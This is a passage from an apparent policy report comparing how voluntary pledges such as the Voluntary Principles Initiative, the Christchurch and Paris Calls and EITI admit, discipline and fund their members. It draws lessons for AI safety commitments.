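The Board has more control under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Compliance Review Process* (2026), which it approved in December 2024. A member or the secretariat can bring it an allegation, and the Board decides whether the matter is credible and serious enough to pursue. If so, it talks to the accused and to anyone else it chooses. It then asks whether the allegation, if true, would meet one of five grounds for termination:

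- serious or sustained unwillingness or inability to carry out the principles in good faith;
- sustained neglect of duties such as paying fees and submitting reports;
- deliberately giving the initiative false information;
- significant or sustained disregard of efforts to resolve a breach;
- conduct likely to bring the initiative into disrepute, even if it has nothing to do with security.

If none of the grounds applies, the Board can set a corrective plan with a deadline. If one does, the Board investigates further and may recommend that the Plenary end the membership. Most of the grounds concern a member's attitude over time, so a single killing by a guard might meet only the last one. The Board has no deadline for its own decisions.

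Under the 2024 rules, expulsion no longer needs consensus but requires the votes of 75% of the full members present or represented in each of the three groups. If all full members attended, eight of the 29 companies or three of the nine governments could block an expulsion.

The wording can also defeat a motion that every voting member supports. Members with a relevant financial tie to the accused must stay out of the vote, and mining and oil companies often own sites jointly. Read literally, the rule still counts these members as present. If eight of the 29 companies stepped aside, the motion would fail even if the other 21 all supported it. A drafter can avoid this by calculating the percentage from the votes cast.

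The 2024 rules also have a slower procedure for members that neglect basic duties, such as reporting. The Board generally gives them 6 to 24 months to meet those duties. The Plenary can then declare them inactive, which takes away their vote and their place at meetings. If they make no reasonable effort for another two years, the Board can recommend expulsion. A member that ignores every warning can therefore remain a member for between two and a half and four years, plus the wait for a meeting. An expelled member can reapply after 12 months.

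Since January 2026, corporate and NGO members have also had to offer a complaints channel to people whose rights they may affect. A villager who lives beside a mine, for example, can use this channel, but the first body to hear the complaint may be the company it is about.

### Amnesty's departure and the case for confidentiality

Amnesty International, which had taken part since the beginning, withdrew in 2013 because it had concluded that the members were not willing to build strong enough systems for holding companies to account. Its departure removed a critic that could vote. It may also have helped the remaining NGOs argue for change, since members agreed to the verification presentations two years later, but the timing alone does not prove this. Human Rights Watch has remained a member.

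The disagreement dated from the early years, when most companies emphasised the word "voluntary" and most NGOs wanted measurement and firmer enforcement, according to *Moving Beyond Voluntarism* by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research group. The founding governments seemed to prefer leaving the matter ambiguous, which spared them another responsibility.

Members may not quote what others say in meetings or identify who said it, and the files from a compliance review stay confidential permanently, even after a member leaves. The initiative says this encourages frank discussion, and the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *2025 Annual Plenary* (2025) described that year's meeting as a "safe space". Companies have reason to want this privacy, because a manager who admits that soldiers beat a protester outside the gates may give evidence to the protester's lawyers, expose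 a witness to revenge, or offend the government whose army guards the site. Governments have a similar interest, because a diplomat can criticise another country's police more bluntly in private.

These are good reasons to protect testimony, but weaker reasons to withhold results. The Board could keep witnesses' identities secret and still announce that it had upheld a complaint against a named company and set a plan to correct the problem. Without such announcements, outsiders cannot tell whether a scheme disciplines its members privately or not at all.

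The membership list has the same weakness. FIDH's list from April 2021 includes the Netherlands, Norway and two Norwegian companies, Equinor and Norsk Hydro. None of them was on the initiative's own list in October 2026, and that list does not explain their absence. Members can resign at any time without giving a reason, and a resignation takes effect as soon as the Board receives notice. The initiative also removes expelled members from its website. A company that expects to be voted out can therefore resign first, and the public list will look the same as if it had been expelled. The public record does not appear to show that any company has been expelled over the conduct of its guards.

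### Easy entry and automatic delisting

A company can apply to join the UN Global Compact in a few clicks. It does not have to prove that it already follows the Compact's principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, but it must report on its progress each year. Under the rules in force for most of the 2010s, the Compact labelled a company "non-communicating" if it missed a reporting deadline. If the company had still not reported a year later, the Compact delisted it and published its name.

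By January 2011 the Compact had removed just over 2,000 companies, roughly a quarter of all that had ever joined, and had about 6,000 active business members. Total removals passed 5,000 by the mid-2010s. The organisers could remove so many partly because no board had to vote on each removal. The Voluntary Principles Initiative would need a vote of three groups to remove a company.

Automatic delisting depends almost entirely on whether a company filed a report. A small firm with nobody to write one could be removed, while a multinational with a large communications department and a poor labour record could keep filing and stay. The Compact has a separate procedure for allegations of serious abuse, but it relies mainly on dialogue. The thousands of removals are good evidence that the Compact enforced its reporting rule, but almost no evidence of whether the remaining members behaved well.

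### Twitter leaves the European Union's code

Under the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, online platforms and others make promises such as cutting off advertising money for false stories and working with fact-checkers. Twitter signed the first version in 2018 and a stronger one in June 2022, four months before Elon Musk bought the company. In February 2023 the European Commission criticised Twitter's first report under the new version for lacking data and leaving out its work with fact-checkers. Twitter left the code that May. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, announced the departure and warned that the company's legal obligations would remain.

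Breton meant the Digital Services Act, an EU law that began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. That December the Commission opened formal proceedings against the company, by then called X, partly over its measures against the manipulation of information. Two years later the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. Leaving the code was not an offence or a basis for the fine. But the Commission could still enforce a statute after X left, while the governments behind the Seoul commitments would have no such statute if an AI developer withdrew.

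In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators recognised the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July. Joining is still voluntary, but for the largest platforms, independent auditors now check the commitments each year, and regulators can take into account a refusal to participate without a proper explanation.

Some companies cut back their commitments before the change. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments, although it remained a signatory. Anyone monitoring only the list of signatories would have missed this. A pledge that lets members choose among its commitments needs a public record of which ones each member has accepted and which it has dropped.

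### Choosing the rules

| Rule | Effect on membership | Effect on credibility | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | Grows quickly | Low until members have reported | Many members never file a second report |
| Selective entry | Stays small | Higher, if the tests are hard to pass | Applicants stay in the trial tier for years |
| Private discipline | Reassures cautious companies | Depends on trusting the organisers | No published decisions, and critics resign |
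| Public discipline | Deters companies that fear lawsuits | Higher, if the organisers use it | Members stop admitting to problems |
| Free exit | Makes signing less risky | Weak when a member is in trouble | Names vanish just before a report or ruling |
| Exit with notice and reasons | May put off some companies | Higher, because departures carry information | Members stay on the list but stop taking part |

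Selective entry is awkward for an AI pledge because only a few companies build frontier models, and governments may most want to include the one with the weakest precautions. Turning that company away would protect the pledge's reputation, in line with club theory, but would leave the most worrying developer without any commitments. A trial tier is a better answer if the public list marks trial members, as the Voluntary Principles Initiative's does, and if trial membership lapses after a fixed period.

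Companies also should not decide alone whether a competitor can join. If government buyers preferred signatories, a vote by OpenAI and Google to exclude a smaller developer could look like an attempt to keep it out of the market. The Voluntary Principles Initiative reduces this risk by requiring support from governments and NGOs, and it applies its competition policy throughout its compliance reviews.

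Discipline works best if the organisers separate missing paperwork from bad conduct. The penalty for a missing report can be automatic, as in the Global Compact, because no deliberation is needed. An allegation that a company released a dangerous model needs an investigation. Some of the evidence may have to stay private, but the organisers can still publish the result. A range of penalties also helps, because organisers who can only expel a company may do nothing about a moderate breach. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, for example, can suspend a country without removing it.

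A reasonable exit rule would require 90 days' notice, a published explanation and a final report. The secretariat would keep former members on a dated public list, noting any complaint still open when they left. A company could ignore the notice period, since the pledge does not bind it, but the secretariat could record on the list that the company left without notice.

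## Keeping a pledge going after the signing: the Christchurch and Paris Calls

Rules on reporting and discipline do little unless somebody has the money and staff to apply them. The Christchurch Call has had a secretariat since 2019, first inside New Zealand's government and now in a charity. The Paris Call, which France launched six months earlier, has many more supporters but has never had much of an organisation to run it.

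### From the attack to 25 commitments

On 15 March 2019 a gunman in Christchurch killed 51 people and broadcast the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of these as users tried to upload them, so roughly 300,000 appeared on the site before Facebook removed them.

Over the next two months, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and President Macron of France negotiated a text with the large technology companies. The governments consulted civil society groups only once the text was final and allowed no changes, Badiei (2024) recalls in *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder Community*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Christchurch Call to eliminate terrorist & violent extremist content online* (2019) credits the text to 8 companies,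 17 governments and the European Commission.

Of the 25 commitments in the Christchurch Call, five are for governments, seven are for companies and 13 are for both. The government commitments include building resistance to extremist ideas through education and encouraging responsible news coverage of attacks. Companies promise to publish and enforce rules against terrorist content, let users appeal against removals, and review whether their algorithms steer people towards such material. They also promise regular public reports on how much terrorist content they remove, "in a way that is measurable", so outsiders can check this promise more easily than most of the others.

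The joint commitments include helping smaller platforms, supporting research and preparing a shared response to attacks. If one of these is not carried out, it is hard to say who failed to act. A few commitments would be almost impossible to break, such as the promise to "acknowledge" that members may want to cooperate on other harmful content.

### Who joined and who stayed

Governments and companies join the Christchurch Call by accepting its whole text, including its support for human rights and a free, open and secure internet. Ardern told Axios that this requirement complicates membership for some governments, and that non-democracies and the companies based in them could apply the Call's standards without joining. The United States stayed out in 2019, citing free speech, and joined under President Biden in 2021.

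OpenAI, Anthropic, Discord and Vimeo joined the Christchurch Call at a summit in Paris in November 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). The existing text suited the two AI developers poorly because most of the company commitments concern material that users upload or stream, whereas a chatbot produces its own answers. The joint commitments on research and technical tools applied more directly to the two developers.

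No government or company appears to have left. The secretariat counted 56 governments and 19 companies in both May 2024 and January 2025. X was still a member, although it had left the European Union's disinformation code. Staying requires little of a company, because the Call has "virtually no reporting requirements", as Axios put it, and a company can cut its moderation staff and remain a member.

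### Crisis protocols and shared fingerprints

The most practical follow-up has been on livestreamed attacks. Members of the Christchurch Call agreed on a Crisis Response Protocol that defines a crisis and sets out what governments and companies should each do and how they will contact one another. The European Union has its own protocol, and the companies work through a third, run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT).

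Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017. After the Christchurch attack they turned it into an independent organisation with its own staff, and the Call commits companies to invest in it. GIFCT had 19 members in September 2022 and 44 by November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). Its entry requirements are stricter than the Call's. Applicants must ban terrorist activity in their terms of service, handle complaints and appeals, publish data regularly and publicly commit to human rights.

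GIFCT's main tool is a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos. A company that finds a copy of an attack video computes its hash and adds it to the database. Other members can then check new uploads against the hash without exchanging the video itself, and each decides under its own rules whether to remove a match. But cropping or recolouring the footage may produce a version that no longer matches, and companies outside GIFCT can't use the database. A wrong entry can also lead several platforms to remove a lawful video.

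Members rehearsed GIFCT's emergency procedure, the Content Incident Protocol, in Wellington in December 2019. GIFCT activated the protocol for six attacks, according to its *Content Incident Protocol*. It has since replaced the protocol with a broader category for content made by attackers, according to its *Incident Response Activity*.

### What happened after Buffalo

On 14 May 2022 a gunman who had copied much of the Christchurch attacker's manifesto killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He streamed the shooting on Twitch, a video platform owned by Amazon, one of the Call's first signatories. *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, is the most thorough account of how the companies responded.

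| | Christchurch, March 2019 | Buffalo, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Facebook | Twitch |
| Length of broadcast | 17 minutes | Under 25 minutes, with the shooting only at the end |
| Platform's response | Removed the video after the broadcast had ended | Cut the broadcast within two minutes of the first violence |
| Live viewers | Fewer than 200 | 28 or fewer |
| Spread of copies | Facebook removed 1.5 million in 24 hours | Millions of views across several platforms |

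AP's *Social media yanking shooting videos faster if not by much* compares Twitch's two minutes with the 17 minutes that Facebook needed in 2019. This understates the improvement, because 17 minutes was the length of a broadcast that Facebook never interrupted. The first user complaint reached Facebook 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Twitch had also improved on its own record. When a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in October 2019, about 2,200 people watched the recording on Twitch before the company removed it.

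Copies were much harder to stop. GIFCT activated its protocol at 4.52 p.m., about two hours after the shooting, and ended it the next evening. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) reports that members added hashes for about 870 visually distinct items in that time, including 130 videos. That number measures how many altered versions people made, not how many people saw them.

Many users avoided the database by posting links on large platforms to copies on small ones. One copy on the video host Streamable drew more than three million views. Tech Policy Press' *Internet Trolls Should Not Dictate the Terms of Public Exposure to Hate* reports that Facebook users shared a single link over 12,000 times before it was removed. GIFCT had announced in 2021 that it would add web addresses and PDF manifestos to the database, but neither was ready at the time of the attack. By 19 May, Tech Against Terrorism,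 a UN-backed group that alerts platforms to such material, had found 105 distinct copies of the video and manifesto on 26 platforms.

The Call's coordinator, the New Zealand official Paul Ash, nevertheless said in RNZ's *New online tools helped stop Buffalo shooting from going 'viral'* (2022) that the footage had not spread the way the Christchurch video did. RNZ published the interview about a day after the shooting, while GIFCT's emergency response was still running. In the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*, however, the digital forensics expert Hany Farid called the spread the same problem as in 2019, "despite years of promises from the tech industry".

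A shooting in Memphis four months later makes it harder to credit the protocols with any particular result. The gunman streamed part of the attack on Facebook, and GIFCT activated the same protocol, but the footage spread much less than Buffalo's. Ofcom concluded that the companies' responses had played very little part in the difference. A small group of ideological followers was determined to circulate the Buffalo footage. Because the protocol was active both times, the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without it. But two attacks can produce very different amounts of sharing under the same rules, which weakens any simple comparison of Christchurch with Buffalo.

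Ofcom still judged that the Call, GIFCT and similar efforts had noticeably reduced the spread of attack footage since 2019. That judgment is reasonable for the large platforms, where shared hashes helped companies find copies. The small platforms outside GIFCT were the larger gap in 2022, and a voluntary pledge can't close it alone. The protocols also depend on companies using them, and in November 2023 Ardern complained that firms had often not deployed them properly after Hamas attacked Israel that October.

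### The assessments that members kept private

New Zealand and France set up the Christchurch Call Advisory Network in late 2019 to give civil society the say it had lacked when the Call was drafted. More than 50 organisations and individuals joined. Part of their job was to give independent advice on whether the Call's members were keeping their commitments.

The network eventually tried to assess the signatories one by one. It surveyed them, added its own research and showed the finished reports to the governments. Senior officials and executives who had taken no part in the exercise objected. The network then heard that some countries would stop dealing with it if it published, and a majority of its members voted to withhold the reports. Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project resigned over this. Its *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2023) blamed governments that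 disliked criticism and civil society groups that wanted to keep their access to officials.

That account comes from one side of the dispute, but no set of assessments of individual members has appeared. The organisers have published less demanding material, including a summary of their 2021 survey of members and a progress report for the November 2023 summit. According to Axios, the only companies included in the progress report were Google and Microsoft.

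The work on recommendation algorithms went further, though slowly. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, began a project to let outsiders study how platforms choose what users see. The first commitment was $1.5 million. The Spinoff pointed out in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement* that the biggest platforms weren't taking part. Microsoft announced its role in *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022) and, according to OpenMined, pledged $500,000.

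Under the project's method, a researcher writes code that runs on the company's data, and the company returns only the results. Software first adds a little random noise to them so that nobody can work out what any one user did. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* describes successful audits at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and at the French video site Dailymotion. These showed that outsiders can examine a recommendation system without exposing users or trade secrets, two risks that companies often cite when they refuse access. The audits couldn't establish whether Facebook, YouTube or TikTok steers people towards extremism.

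### From a government office to a charity

The Christchurch Call's secretariat worked inside New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet for its first five years. Ardern left office in January 2023, and her party lost that year's election. In May 2024 the new prime minister, Christopher Luxon, and Macron announced that a charity would take over. Public funding ended on 30 June. According to Scoop, the Christchurch Call Foundation, based in Wellington, became the secretariat the next day, with money from members and charitable donors. Ardern became its unpaid patron.

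*The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding* (Wolbers, 2024) defended the change. Wolbers argued that a body outside government is less likely to come under the control of one state or the United Nations, and that New Zealand's taxpayers shouldn't have to pay alone for a global problem. Wolbers also argued that companies that contribute have more reason to take the work seriously than those that signed for publicity. Wolbers previously worked for the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions. The board had received over $280 million from Meta, yet the company had carried out only 71% of its recommendations.

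The secretariat discouraged criticism of members even when governments funded it, as the dispute over the advisory network's reports shows, so public money did not guarantee its independence. Now that it needs money from Meta or Microsoft, it has to avoid offending companies too, and may be slow to criticise them. Badiei wanted the Call's members and civil society groups to nominate and elect the foundation's board, much as different groups choose directors of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. An elected board could protect the staff from pressure by a single large donor, provided the donors didn't control the election.

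The foundation reported to New Zealand's Charities Register that it received about NZ$3.7 million and spent about NZ$2.3 million in its first financial year, which ended in March 2025. The income figure does not separate company donations from charitable grants. Carnegie Corporation, an American philanthropic foundation, made a one-year grant in December 2024 and a two-year grant in March 2026, according to Carnegie Corporation's *The Christchurch Call Foundation*. Such grants make the Christchurch foundation less dependent on companies, but its staff have to keep applying for them.

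### The foundation's work in 2025 and 2026

The foundation does some of its work privately. Ash, now its chief executive, told The Spinoff (*What does Mark Zuckerberg's big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call?*, 2025) that the Christchurch video had appeared somewhat more often on X after Elon Musk cut the moderation staff. The secretariat contacted X each time, and X removed the copies. Ash was also satisfied that Meta, which had just dropped its fact-checkers, had kept its policy on terrorist content. This work is useful, but the public has only the secretariat's account of how quickly X responded.

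In early 2025 the Christchurch Call partnered with ROOST, a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord created to supply free safety software. The aim is to give small platforms tools for finding terrorist material, which would address one of the main weaknesses that the Buffalo shooting exposed.

Much of the newer work concerns AI. An adviser to the Call hoped to offer gaming moderators a chatbot for people drifting towards extremism, but in April 2026 its developer was still testing it and had no release date, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). That November, Moskovitz (2026) shared a notice advertising the launch of a joint report on AI and violent extremism.

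The largest AI project is Elevate, a test of how 11 chatbots respond to people who may be moving towards violence. Windeler and Rice describe the method in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* Researchers write opening messages based on what extremists and their sympathisers post online, and experts check that the messages are realistic. A simulated user then talks with each chatbot for several turns, because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. Judges score the whole conversation against criteria agreed with members of the Call.

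In some conversations the user is looking for information and the chatbot should recognise when to refuse, while in others the user has a grievance that the chatbot should avoid inflaming. Mackenzie Rice of the foundation told Jankowicz (*Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, 2026) that a chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges decide it has, because even experts disagree about where harm begins.

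Elevate applies the same test to every product, which the foundation has not done for the 25 commitments. A poor score wouldn't show that a company had broken its pledge, because the commitments don't mention chatbots. But the project gives AI developers a reason to stay involved with a pledge written for social media. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, Ash (2026) worries that attention and money are moving from older online safety forums to new ones for AI. The foundation may be protecting itself by working on both.

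### The Paris Call after its launch

Macron launched the Paris Call at a UN internet conference in November 2018 with about 370 supporters, about 50 of them states. Its nine principles include protecting the core systems of the internet, limiting the spread of malicious software, improving everyday security habits and promoting international norms. Organisations that endorse the text online don't have to submit a plan, report on their progress or pay a fee.

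The list has since grown to more than 1,200. In November 2021, three years after the launch, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in Paris that the United States would join. American companies such as Microsoft had supported the Call from the start. China and Russia, two of the governments that Western officials most often accuse of serious cyberattacks, have not endorsed it.

France and its partners set up six working groups in November 2020, which reported a year later. One argued for giving companies and civil society a larger role in UN talks on cybersecurity. Another worked on an index of stability in cyberspace, and a third produced advice on securing technology supply chains. The groups let willing supporters work together, but none was assigned to check whether a particular state or company was following the nine principles.

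The Paris Call now appears to be largely dormant. France has not announced its end, and diplomats can still cite the text, but there has been little public sign of joint work on a similar scale since 2021. More recently, French officials have worked with Britain on the Pall Mall Process, a narrower project on commercial hacking tools that began in 2024.

Several supporters of the Paris Call have been accused of the kind of conduct it addresses, including Hungary and Poland, which both endorsed it at its launch. In 2021 journalists reported that reporters in Hungary had been targeted with Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone. A senior lawmaker from the ruling party later acknowledged that the interior ministry had bought it. In Poland, the Canadian research group Citizen Lab found that someone had used Pegasus to hack the phone of the opposition's campaign chief during the 2019 election.

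It is harder to say whether Hungary or Poland breached the Paris Call. Its principle on elections covers only interference by foreign actors, not a government spying on its own opposition. The principle on protecting individuals concerns "significant, indiscriminate or systemic harm", and a government could reply that its surveillance was targeted and lawful. The best argument against the two countries rests on the introduction, where supporters reaffirm that people have the same rights online as offline.

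The accusations against the United States fit the principles more closely. In October 2025 China's security ministry said that the US National Security Agency had hacked the centre that keeps China's standard time, in attacks that began in 2022. If this is true, the United States hacked critical infrastructure soon after endorsing its protection. China has an interest in making the accusation, and the Paris Call has no procedure for examining the evidence or asking the United States to respond.

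### Money, staff and sponsors

| | Christchurch Call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A government office until June 2024, then a foundation | The French Foreign Ministry, with outside partners |
| Money | New Zealand's budget, then companies and charitable donors | No separate public budget appears to exist |
| Entry | Acceptance of 25 commitments | Online endorsement of nine principles |
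| Reporting | Companies promise public data on removals; no regular report to the secretariat | None |
| Assessment of members | Advisers wrote reports but did not publish them | Never attempted |
| Recent activity | AI testing, safety tools, contact with platforms | Little visible joint work since 2021 |

Staffing probably explains much of the difference in activity. The Christchurch Call had someone in Wellington whose job was to phone X when the video reappeared, and to find new work when the original problem became less urgent. The Paris Call's supporters had to organise themselves. After their working groups reported, they had no recurring shared task like the Christchurch Call's work on livestreamed attacks.

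Size may also have mattered, because a secretariat can keep in touch with 75 members but would need a far larger staff to keep track of all the Paris Call's supporters, many of which are small organisations with little connection to one another.

Both pledges have depended heavily on a few politicians. The Christchurch Call survived Ardern's departure partly because the new government agreed to an orderly handover and Ardern kept working for the Call. Macron, who launched the Paris Call and co-founded the Christchurch Call, is due to leave office in May 2027. If a pledge is to outlast its founders, it needs funding committed for several years, from more than one kind of donor, before an election makes the subject less popular.

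Having money and staff did not lead to an honest public account of which members were keeping their promises. The Christchurch advisers had done the research, but they depended on the goodwill of the members they were assessing. Organisers could avoid this dependence by having every signatory agree, on joining, that independent assessors will publish their findings by a fixed date. Members could correct errors and attach a reply, but not stop publication.

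## Scoring and suspending members: the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), based in Oslo, publishes its scores for member countries, including low ones, and can suspend or eventually remove countries that fall short. EITI's *2025 Progress Report* counts 55 member countries, including Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. No major technology pledge has a comparable system, so EITI is a useful case for studying how governments react when a voluntary scheme tries to discipline them.

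### What members agree to publish

In EITI's basic exercise, oil, gas and mining companies report their taxes, royalties and other payments, government agencies report their receipts, and an independent firm compares the two. If a company reports paying $50 million and the treasury recorded only $40 million, someone must explain the difference. UK EITI, the national branch, says the accounting firm BDO makes this comparison every year in Britain. The current standard, adopted in 2023, also covers contracts, licences, state-owned oil companies and the ultimate owners of private ones.

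A group of officials, companies and civil society organisations oversees the work in each country. An international Board sits above these national groups. It has a chair and 20 representatives, who come from governments, companies and civil society and decide by consensus.

EITI can suspend only countries. Companies that back the initiative, such as BHP and Rio Tinto, are "supporting companies", and EITI holds them to a separate, much looser list of expectations.

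### How validation works

Validation is EITI's periodic scored assessment of a country. Under rules that EITI (2025) revised in May 2025, a new member must publish its first data within 18 months and start its first validation within two and a half years of joining.

The national group first collects evidence on each requirement, and EITI's secretariat invites public comments on how well government, companies and civil society take part. A validation team from the secretariat then reviews the file, discusses its first findings with the national group and drafts an assessment. The group has four weeks to send corrections and further evidence. A Board committee reviews the final version, and the Board decides the scores. EITI keeps the papers confidential until that decision, then publishes them. A government can ask the Board to reconsider, but it cannot keep the assessment private, as the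 Christchurch Call's members did with theirs.

One obvious weakness of the arrangement is that the same secretariat grades countries and advises them on how to prepare, although a different team does each job.

Each requirement gets a fixed number of points. A country that has improved on a requirement since its last validation without reaching the next rating can get 10 extra points for it, as the figures in brackets show.

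| Rating | Points for one requirement | Overall score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 100 | 91 or more | Next validation in 4 to 5 years |
| Very good | 90 | 80 to 90 | Next validation in 4 to 5 years |
| Good | 70 (80) | 65 to 79 | Next validation in 3 to 4 years |
| Limited | 50 (60) | 50 to 64 | Next validation in 2 to 4 years |
| Poor | 25 (35) | 25 to 49 | Temporary suspension; next validation in 2 to 3 years |
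| Very poor | 0 | 0 to 24 | Temporary suspension; next validation in 2 to 3 years |

The requirements fall into three components: stakeholder engagement, transparency, and outcomes and impact. Assessors average the points within each component and then average the three components. The Board can add up to three points if a country has used EITI to tackle problems such as corruption or weak tax collection. Liberia received an additional point in July 2026 and finished with 80, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Earns 'Very Good' Eiti Rating* (2026). With 79, it would have been in the "good" band and faced its next validation sooner.

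A high average can include one very bad result, so the Board must suspend a country that scores poorly on the engagement of government, companies or civil society, even if its overall score is high. For example, a country that scored 25 on civil society engagement and 100 on everything else would be suspended, although its overall score would be almost 94, which is "leading". A pledge on AI could include a similar rule, so that a company couldn't make up for skipping its safety tests by publishing excellent reports.

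The Board also lists corrective actions, which the country normally must complete by its next validation. The secretariat checks the worst-rated requirements halfway through that period. The Board may suspend the country if none of the three components has improved by the next validation, or if one has clearly got worse. It delists countries that repeatedly fail to make progress.

### Senegal's 89 points

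The Board's March 2026 decision on Senegal, set out in full in EITI's *Résultat de la Validation du Sénégal* (2026), shows how scores are calculated.

Senegal averaged 92.5 on outcomes and impact, with 100 for its work plan and 90 on each of the other three requirements. It averaged 87.5 on stakeholder engagement, with 100 for the government's commitment, 90 each for companies and civil society, and 70 for the running of the national group, partly because some members did not attend regularly. On transparency it averaged 81 across 23 scored requirements, with 100 on one, 90 on twelve, 70 on nine and 50 on one.

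(92.5 + 87.5 + 81) ÷ 3 = 87

The Board added two points for effectiveness, which brought Senegal's overall score to 89, or "very good". It also set 11 corrective actions, one for each requirement on which Senegal scored below 90. Senegal has until 1 October 2030 to complete them. That is a long time to leave known faults uncorrected, though a government that has to change its mining laws may need several years.

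### Do the scores reward paperwork?

Critics say validation measures how well a country documents its mining industry, not how well it runs the industry. Senegal's scorecard gives them some support. Senegal scored 50 on transfers to local communities. Mining communities had still not received money that the law entitled them to, and the Board asked the government to make sure they were paid. A score of 90 on that requirement would have raised Senegal's total by about 0.6 points, slightly less than the gain of about 0.8 from scoring 100 instead of 90 for its work plan.

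This happens because the three components count equally, although two of them have only four requirements each. One requirement in either of those counts almost six times as much as one of Senegal's 23 transparency requirements. Anyone designing a scoring system that averages components this way should check how much each item counts toward the total.

A well-staffed country can also gain from knowing what the assessors want. In October 2025, the British group went through its draft ratings to find where more evidence might raise them, according to minutes published by UK EITI (2025). The four weeks for comments exist for this purpose, but a poorer country with two people in its national office will find it harder to do the same. EITI's *United Kingdom 2025 Validation Report* (2025) gave Britain a score of 87.5 the following month.

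EITI responds that validation does consider results. Assessors interview officials, companies and civil society groups, and one of the three components concerns outcomes. EITI says the extra points and other changes introduced in July 2025 better capture progress and impact. An official of Nigeria's national office, quoted by EnviroNews Nigeria, said the scheme was "no longer a narrow checklist". But in Senegal's case, the outcomes component consisted of a work plan, public debate, accessible data and follow-up on recommendations. Most of these are still activities rather than results, and three points out of roughly a hundred is a small reward for impact.

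A better defence of scoring disclosure is that a country should be able to publish embarrassing figures without losing points. Cameroon's EITI report for 2023 showed official gold exports of 22 kilograms, while the United Arab Emirates alone recorded imports of more than 15 tonnes from Cameroon that year. The mines ministry responded with new rules for small-scale gold mining. In Liberia, the national group referred suspicious payments to the anti-corruption commission, which led to plans for an audit of all mining payments since 2018. If a score fell whenever a report exposed smuggling, governments would have a reason to leave the smuggling out. Scoring disclosure avoids this, but it means a high score is not evidence of honest government. Whether disclosure reduces corruption or raises revenue is a separate question.

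### Who gets suspended, and why

The Board has suspended at least 15 countries since EITI began, some more than once. It delists countries less often. Those it has delisted include Equatorial Guinea in 2010, Gabon in 2013 and Honduras in 2025.

The simplest ground for suspension is late data. A country must publish its 2023 figures by the end of 2025, for example, and the Board must suspend it if it misses the deadline. The Board can also suspend a country because of a coup or war, as it did with Myanmar after the army seized power in February 2021. Other grounds are restricting civil society and failing to make progress. The Board suspended Honduras for failing to make progress. Two assessments found that its government had largely stopped taking part and that its national group was not overseeing anything.

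Even the automatic rule leaves the Board some discretion in practice. A country suspended for late data is supposed to be delisted if the suspension lasts more than a year. The Board suspended Ethiopia on this ground in July 2022. By 2025 Ethiopia's national group had not met for three years and its national office had been disbanded, yet the Board only removed the country from the validation schedule, according to EITI's *The Board agreed to remove Ethiopia from the Validation schedule* (2025). The progress report for that year still lists Ethiopia as a member. The civil war may be a good reason for patience, but the list of members does not show that Ethiopia's membership is mostly nominal.

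The deadlines seem to work for governments that want to stay. Guyana, which EITI suspended in 2020, submitted its 2023 report just before the December 2025 deadline, according to OilNOW's *2023 EITI country report out, 2024 submission pending*. In 2026 Nigeria asked to postpone its validation by 12 months because an important report would not be ready until October. The Board refused, according to ThisDay's *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request* (2026). Arise News' *EITI assessors commend Nigeria's progress in extractive sector transparency* describes the assessors' mission to Nigeria, which they had completed by August. Both governments took the deadlines seriously, but neither case proves that they did so because they feared suspension.

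### Azerbaijan

Azerbaijan was one of EITI's early successes. In 2009 it became the first country the Board declared compliant with the rules then in force. Its oil revenue data was good, and the government often mentioned its compliant status to investors.

The problem was who could discuss the data. From 2014 the government tightened its laws on foreign grants to NGOs, froze the bank accounts of many groups and prosecuted prominent activists. Some organisations in the national EITI coalition could no longer pay their staff. Natural Resource Governance Institute's *EITI Should Do Better to Protect Civic Space* explains that EITI's rules on civil society protect anyone who expresses views on how a country manages its natural resources, not only those who take part in EITI, and that EITI assesses whether such people can speak, organise and operate freely.

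The Board moved slowly. In April 2015 it downgraded Azerbaijan from compliant member to candidate. In October 2016 it told the government to ease the restrictions by the next Board meeting or face suspension. Azerbaijan simplified some of its rules on grants, but the Board judged this insufficient and suspended the country on 9 March 2017. The next day Azerbaijan announced that it was leaving the EITI and called the decision unfair.

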